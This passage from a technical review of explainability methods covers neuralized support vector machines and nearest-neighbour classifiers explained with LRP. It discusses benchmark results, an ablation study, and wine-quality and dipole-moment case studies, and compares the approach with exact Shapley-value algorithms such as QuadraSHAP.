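|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.5) | 0.77 | 15.2 |
| (−3, 0) | 0.0001 | 40 |

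Rewriting the support vector machine as a neural network preserves only its decision boundary, as was the case for hard k-means. Rewriting the one-class model preserved the ranking of points, because outlierness was a decreasing function of the original score, and rewriting soft k-means preserved its cluster probabilities.

The difference between $f$ and $g$ matters for unfamiliar inputs. The point $(-3,0)$ resembles no training example, and a user who reads a small $f$ as a warning would treat its class with caution. An explanation of $g$ distributes 40 units of evidence for the same point, more than for an input right next to a positive training point. This explanation shows why the input is on the positive side of the boundary. Explaining why the model's output is high or low requires a different method.

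### Nearest neighbours by rank

A nearest-neighbour classifier outputs only a vote count, which jumps when a neighbour changes and is constant almost everywhere else, so gradient methods get a gradient of zero for nearly every input.

The vote can nevertheless be expressed through distances. Let $k = 2q-1$ be odd. The positive class wins if it has at least $q$ of the $k$ nearest points, and this happens exactly when the $q$-th nearest positive point is closer than the $q$-th nearest negative one. The network therefore has the same detection neurons, without biases, and replaces the soft operations with ranked ones:

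$$z_{ij} = (x-m_{ij})^\top w_{ij}, \qquad h_j = \underset{i\in C_+}{\text{rmax}^q}\{z_{ij}\}, \qquad g = \underset{j\in C_-}{\text{rmin}^q}\{h_j\}$$

Here $\text{rmax}^q$ returns the $q$-th largest value and $\text{rmin}^q$ the $q$-th smallest. The sets $C_+$ and $C_-$ now contain all training points of each class.

For example, let the input be 0 on a line, with positive points at 1, 2 and 6, negative points at −1.5, −3 and −5, and $k = 3$. The three nearest points are 1, −1.5 and 2, so the positive class wins by two votes to one. The second-nearest points of each class have squared distances of 4 and 9, so $g = 9 - 4 = 5$. The ranked layers give the same result, because the second-largest values for the three negative points are −1.75, 5 and 21, and the second-smallest of these is 5.

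Again, $g$ preserves only the decision. Moving the positive point from 6 to 2.2 and the nearest negative point from −1.5 to −2.5 makes the vote unanimous, but $g$ is still 5.

### From the output to the features

The backward pass first distributes $g$ among pairs of training points. For the support vector machine, each pair receives a product of two shares,

$$R_{ij} = p_i\,p_j\,g(x), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{-\beta d_i}}{\sum_{i'\in C_+} e^{-\beta d_{i'}}}$$

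and $p_j$ has the same form over the negative class. For nearest neighbours, the shares are equal within a band of ranks from $q-\kappa$ to $q+\kappa$ in each class, and zero outside it.

The next step replaces $g$ with the pair's own value $z_{ij}$ and treats the shares as constants, so that relevance depends linearly on the input. The reference point lies somewhere on the line from the origin to the pair's midpoint, at a fraction $\eta$ between 0 and 1. The explanation is then

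$$R = \sum_{i\in C_+}\sum_{j\in C_-} p_i\,p_j\,(x-\eta\, m_{ij})\odot w_{ij}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature. In the experiments, the origin is the average of the data because preprocessing centres every feature.

The choice of $\eta$ can change the sign of a relevance. Suppose a positive support vector at $(2,1)$ and a negative one at $(1,2)$ dominate, and the input is $(1.75, 1.25)$. With the midpoint as reference ($\eta = 1$), each feature receives 0.5. With the origin ($\eta = 0$), they receive 3.5 and −2.5. At $\eta = 0.8$, they receive 1.1 and −0.1, so the second feature counts slightly against the class, although it supports the class when the midpoint is the reference. Sixt and Landgraf criticised this freedom in deep Taylor decomposition, and here $\eta$ makes it an explicit setting.

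The double sum has as many terms as there are pairs, which would be 250,000 with 500 support vectors per class. But $p_i$ does not depend on $j$, and each set of shares adds up to one, so the sum separates. The two extreme cases are

$$R_{\eta=0} = 2x\odot\Big(\sum_i p_i u_i - \sum_j p_j u_j\Big), \qquad R_{\eta=1} = \sum_j p_j (x-u_j)^2 - \sum_i p_i (x-u_i)^2$$

with squares taken feature by feature, and any other explanation is the mixture $(1-\eta)R_{\eta=0} + \eta R_{\eta=1}$. This needs 1,000 terms instead of 250,000, and the whole explanation takes about as much computation as two evaluations of the classifier. The second formula is the midpoint rule for k-means, with nearby training points in place of centroids.

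The relevances do not generally add up to $g$. In the example with three support vectors and $\eta = 1$, the features receive 8.00 and 0.93, which total 8.93, but the output is 8.33. The formula leaves out the bias, and replacing $g$ with $z_{ij}$ shifts the total further.

For nearest neighbours, the discrepancy can be worse. The recommended band is $\kappa = (k-1)/2$, which covers the $k$ nearest points of each class, including points that never voted. In the example on the line, the average squared distance is 13.7 to the three positive points and 12.1 to the three negative ones. With the recommended $\eta = 0.8$, the only feature has a relevance of −1.3, although the classifier chose the positive class. The distant positive point at 6 causes this, even though the vote would be the same without it.

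### Eleven datasets

Bley and colleagues chose their settings on 130 synthetic datasets. For support vector machines they set $\beta = \gamma$ and let $\eta$ grow with the narrowness of the bumps:

$$\eta = 0.4\log_{10}\gamma + 0.4, \quad \text{limited to the range from 0 to 1}$$

This assumes the median distance between data points is one. At $\gamma = 0.1$ the reference is the origin, and at $\gamma = 10$ it lies four fifths of the way to the midpoint.

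They then tested the explanations on 11 other datasets, with up to 300 examples from each, using a version of pixel-flipping that records only the class. Each removal counts as +1 if the class stays the same as the original and −1 if it has changed. The score is the average over the curve, and lower is better. A density estimate fills in the removed features.

LRP came first on six of the datasets for support vector machines, second on two and third on three. For nearest neighbours it beat both occlusion and SHAP on nine. A selection shows the range:

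| Dataset | Features | Occlusion, SVM | SHAP, SVM | LRP, SVM | SHAP, neighbours | LRP, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | 784 | 0.494 | 0.587 | 0.354 | 0.850 | 0.189 |
| BreastMNIST | 784 | 0.185 | 0.345 | 0.040 | 0.728 | 0.267 |
| Catalyst | 49 | −0.186 | −0.040 | −0.116 | 0.487 | 0.369 |
| Wine quality | 11 | 0.359 | 0.326 | 0.277 | 0.426 | 0.393 |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.503 | 0.618 | 0.458 |
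| Raisin | 7 | 0.617 | 0.601 | 0.611 | 0.632 | 0.623 |
| Car evaluation | 6 | 0.090 | 0.023 | 0.058 | 0.067 | 0.111 |

Some of these wins are negligible. The breast cancer model is nearly linear ($\gamma = 0.01$), and almost every method scored the same on it. On a dataset of rice varieties, the squared gradient, usually the weakest method, beat every other method for the support vector machine, scoring 0.647 against 0.696 for LRP (lower is better). SHAP also beat LRP on this dataset for nearest neighbours. The large margins are on medical images, where removing one pixel at a time rarely changes a vote.

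The baselines were also coarse approximations. SHAP averaged over 10 random removal sequences, and Integrated Gradients used 10 steps. Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*, measured how much sampling can distort Shapley values for a Gaussian kernel model. With 10 features, 200 sampled subsets reduced the relative error to about 0.005. With 50 features, the error was still above 1 after 10,000 subsets. Their sampling scheme differs from SHAP's removal sequences, so the figures are not directly comparable, but ten sequences are very few for 784 pixels. SHAP beat LRP for support vector machines only on datasets with six or seven features, which is consistent with sampling error having weakened SHAP on datasets with more features. Exact Shapley values would have been feasible on the small datasets, since six features have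 only 64 subsets.

In defence of the comparison, even 10 sequences take thousands of model evaluations per image, whereas LRP takes the equivalent of two. The experiment therefore shows that LRP is better for a given amount of computation, but not that it would beat well-estimated Shapley values.

The test also favours a method that preserves decisions, because it ignores how far $f$ falls before the class changes. The baselines had to explain the original output, while LRP explained $g$. This puts the baselines at a serious disadvantage for nearest neighbours, where the vote often stays the same after one removal but $g$ changes. Applying occlusion to $g$ would have shown how much of LRP's lead comes from $g$ being a better score to explain.

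### Separating rewriting from propagation

An ablation study on support vector machines compared three explanations: Gradient × Input on the original output $f$, Gradient × Input on the network output $g$, and the full LRP procedure on $g$. Switching from $f$ to $g$ improved the test score on every dataset, and LRP generally improved it further. The gains were largest for narrow bumps, which produce the most pronounced peaks. Together, the two steps lowered the score (lower is better) from 0.222 to 0.040 on BreastMNIST and from 0.460 to 0.277 on the wine data.

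This is the clearest evidence in the literature that the rewriting itself helps, because the method and the classifier stay the same and only the function changes.

With $\beta = \gamma$, the formula for $\eta = 0$ is exactly Gradient × Input on $g$. The second gain, from the last step of the ablation, therefore comes only from moving the reference point from the origin towards the midpoints. On the breast cancer data, the heuristic sets $\eta$ to zero, so the last two explanations are identical. A user with an automatic differentiation tool could get the first gain without any LRP rules.

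The ablation does not include Integrated Gradients or SHAP on $g$, or any variant for nearest neighbours, so a standard method applied to the rewritten score might do as well as LRP.

### Sugar, salt and acidity in white wine

Bley and colleagues used the method to study what makes white wine taste good. The data contain chemical measurements for about 4,900 Portuguese wines, each with a quality score that is the median of at least three blind tastings. An earlier analysis of the same data had ranked the measurements by how strongly they affected a Gaussian support vector machine, but did not show the direction of the effect.

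They trained one classifier with very wide bumps and one with narrower ones, and explained only wines that were not in the training set. With wide bumps, the relevance of each measurement rose or fell in a straight line. With narrower bumps, moderate sugar was best overall. This still held for wines low in chloride (salt), but in wines high in chloride, more sugar steadily lowered the predicted quality. Acidity helped sweet wines and harmed those with little sugar.

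Taste research offers plausible explanations for both patterns. Sugar may make salt taste stronger, and sweetness and acidity balance each other. However, the researchers looked for these explanations after seeing the patterns. They did not test the interactions on other wines or compare them with a simpler model that includes products of features.

The reference point also shapes the curves. The narrower bumps have $\gamma = 0.2$, for which the heuristic gives an $\eta$ of only 0.12. A measurement at its average is then close to the reference, so its relevance is near zero whatever the model has learned. The model mainly determines the sign of the relevance on either side of the average.

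### Kernel regression and the lost unit

Kernel ridge regression predicts a number with a weighted sum of bump-shaped functions, fitted with a penalty on large weights. It has the same formula as a support vector machine, except that the weights can be positive or negative, so the same network applies. Bley and colleagues used this network to explain predictions of molecules' dipole moments, which measure how far their positive and negative charges are separated.

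The training data were two groups of about 6,000 molecules each, with the formulas C₇H₁₀O₂ and C₇H₁₁NO. Molecules within a group contain the same atoms in different arrangements, so only geometry can explain differences in their dipole moments. Each model used one of two descriptions of a molecule. The Coulomb matrix contains the product of the nuclear charges divided by the distance for each pair of atoms, and the Bag of Bonds lists the distances sorted by type of atom pair. The average errors were between 0.40 and 0.51 debye, and models using the Bag of Bonds were more accurate in both groups.

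For one molecule with a high dipole moment from each group, the explanations under both descriptions had a clear direction and emphasised oxygen atoms at the edge of the molecule. This agrees with basic chemistry, because oxygen attracts electrons. The Bag of Bonds model relied on long distances across the molecule, and the Coulomb model relied on short distances between heavier atoms. The Coulomb result is partly due to the description, because its largest entries belong to heavy atoms close together and these entries dominate any squared distance. The study reports no quantitative test of the regression explanations.

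The meaning of these relevances is less clear than the pictures suggest. The rewriting guarantees only that $g$ is zero where $f$ is zero, and for a dipole moment, whose size is never negative, no molecule can lie beyond that boundary. A more useful boundary is a chosen reference value $\tilde y$. Treating it as a negative offset gives

$$g_{\tilde y}(x) = \frac1\gamma\log\frac{S_+(x)}{S_-(x)+\tilde y}$$

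for $\tilde y > 0$, which is positive exactly when the prediction exceeds $\tilde y$. No retraining is necessary, but each reference value needs its own network, and each network preserves one level set of the prediction, the set of inputs that share one predicted value.

Away from that level set, the size of $g$ is a poor guide to the prediction. Suppose the two kernel sums are 5 and 2 debye for one molecule and 50 and 47 debye for another, so that the model predicts 3 debye for both. With $\gamma = 3$ and no reference value, $g$ is 0.31 for the first and 0.02 for the second. With a reference value of 2 debye, both predictions exceed the reference by 1 debye, but $g$ is 0.074 for the first and 0.007 for the second. Because $g$ is computed from a ratio of two quantities in debye, the unit cancels, and $g$ is measured in units of squared distance between molecular descriptions.

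The signs and order of the relevances can still indicate which distances push a molecule above the reference, but a chemist cannot read off how many debye an oxygen atom contributes or compare the strength of an effect in two molecules. Letzgus and colleagues wanted regression explanations to keep this kind of information. Rescaling the relevances to add up to $f(x) - \tilde y$ would only nominally restore the unit, because their proportions would still come from the logarithm.

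### Exact Shapley values for kernel models

A competing line of work explains $f$ itself, so it keeps the unit. *RKHS-SHAP* (2021) used the structure of kernel methods to estimate Shapley values, and the exact algorithm of Mohammadi and colleagues appeared three months before the neuralized classifiers. Still, Bley and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier attempt at an explanation method specific to distance-based classifiers.

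That algorithm, PKeX-Shapley, uses the fact that a Gaussian bump is a product with one factor per feature. It removes a feature by setting its factor to 1, as if the input agreed with every training point on that feature. The resulting Shapley values add up to $f(x)$ minus the sum of all the weights. That sum has the same unit as $f(x)$ but may not equal the prediction for any real input.

Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, made the calculation much faster. If $v_i$ is the factor of feature $i$ in one bump, the Shapley value for that bump is

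$$R_i = (v_i - 1)\int_0^1 \prod_{j\neq i}\big(1-t+t\,v_j\big)\,dt$$

The integral replaces the sum over subsets. At each $t$, every other feature is present with probability $t$, and the product is the average over all such random subsets. A weighted sum over a few values of $t$ approximates the integral, with an error bound computable in advance.

For the example with training points at $(0,0)$ and $(4,0)$, the exact values at $(0.1, 0.5)$ are 0.88 for the first feature and −0.11 for the second, which sum to $f = 0.77$. The neuralized model with the midpoint as reference gives 15.2 and 0. The results differ because the second feature lowers $f$ by moving the input off the peak, but it cannot change the class.

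In their benchmarks on Gaussian kernel models, five or six values of $t$ were enough to guarantee an error below one millionth. QuadraSHAP took 1.5 to 24 seconds to explain each text with 5,000 features on an ordinary processor, while PKeX-Shapley finished none of them within 300 seconds. Each value of $t$ requires roughly one pass over the support vectors and features, so neuralization is now only modestly faster than exact Shapley values for these models. QuadraSHAP can also compare an input with a chosen reference input or with a set of background examples. For a dipole moment, the values would then add up to the difference in debye from a reference molecule. A large background set multiplies the computation.

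Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches on the same flipping test. Such a comparison would show whether LRP still has an advantage when the Shapley values have no sampling error. The Shapley algorithms rely on factors for each feature, so they do not cover the nearest-neighbour vote.

### Other explanations of nearest neighbours

Two months after the neuralized version, *Beyond single-model XAI* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) gave almost the same explanation of nearest neighbours without a network. Its method takes the same number of nearest points from the predicted class and the other class, averages the distance to each group feature by feature, and subtracts one average from the other. With squared differences, this is the formula for $\eta = 1$, except that a final step scales every explanation to length one and so discards its size. The result can therefore be computed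 without the network, but the network formulation adds a proof that the underlying score has the same sign as the vote, and a reason for choosing these neighbours.

They also measured robustness by slightly altering an input, without changing its predicted class, and checking whether the features kept the same ranking. Across five datasets, the nearest-neighbour explanations were on average less stable than those for a random forest and a neural network. Both the model and the explanation method differed in this comparison, so either could account for the difference in stability.

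*Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) looks for a smallest set of features whose values guarantee the class, and for the smallest change to the input that would alter it, instead of assigning scores. Whether a computer can find these efficiently depends on the distance function and on whether the features are discrete or continuous. Such a set guarantees that the class stays the same however the other features change, which a high relevance score does not.

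No paper from 2026 seems to have extended the pairwise network to other classifiers. Xiong and colleagues, who include Montavon and Müller from the 2025 study, define the joint relevance of neurons in several layers. Their framework could describe the layers of the support vector network, where it would measure how much a positive and a negative training point matter together. Their experiments apply it only to VGG-16.
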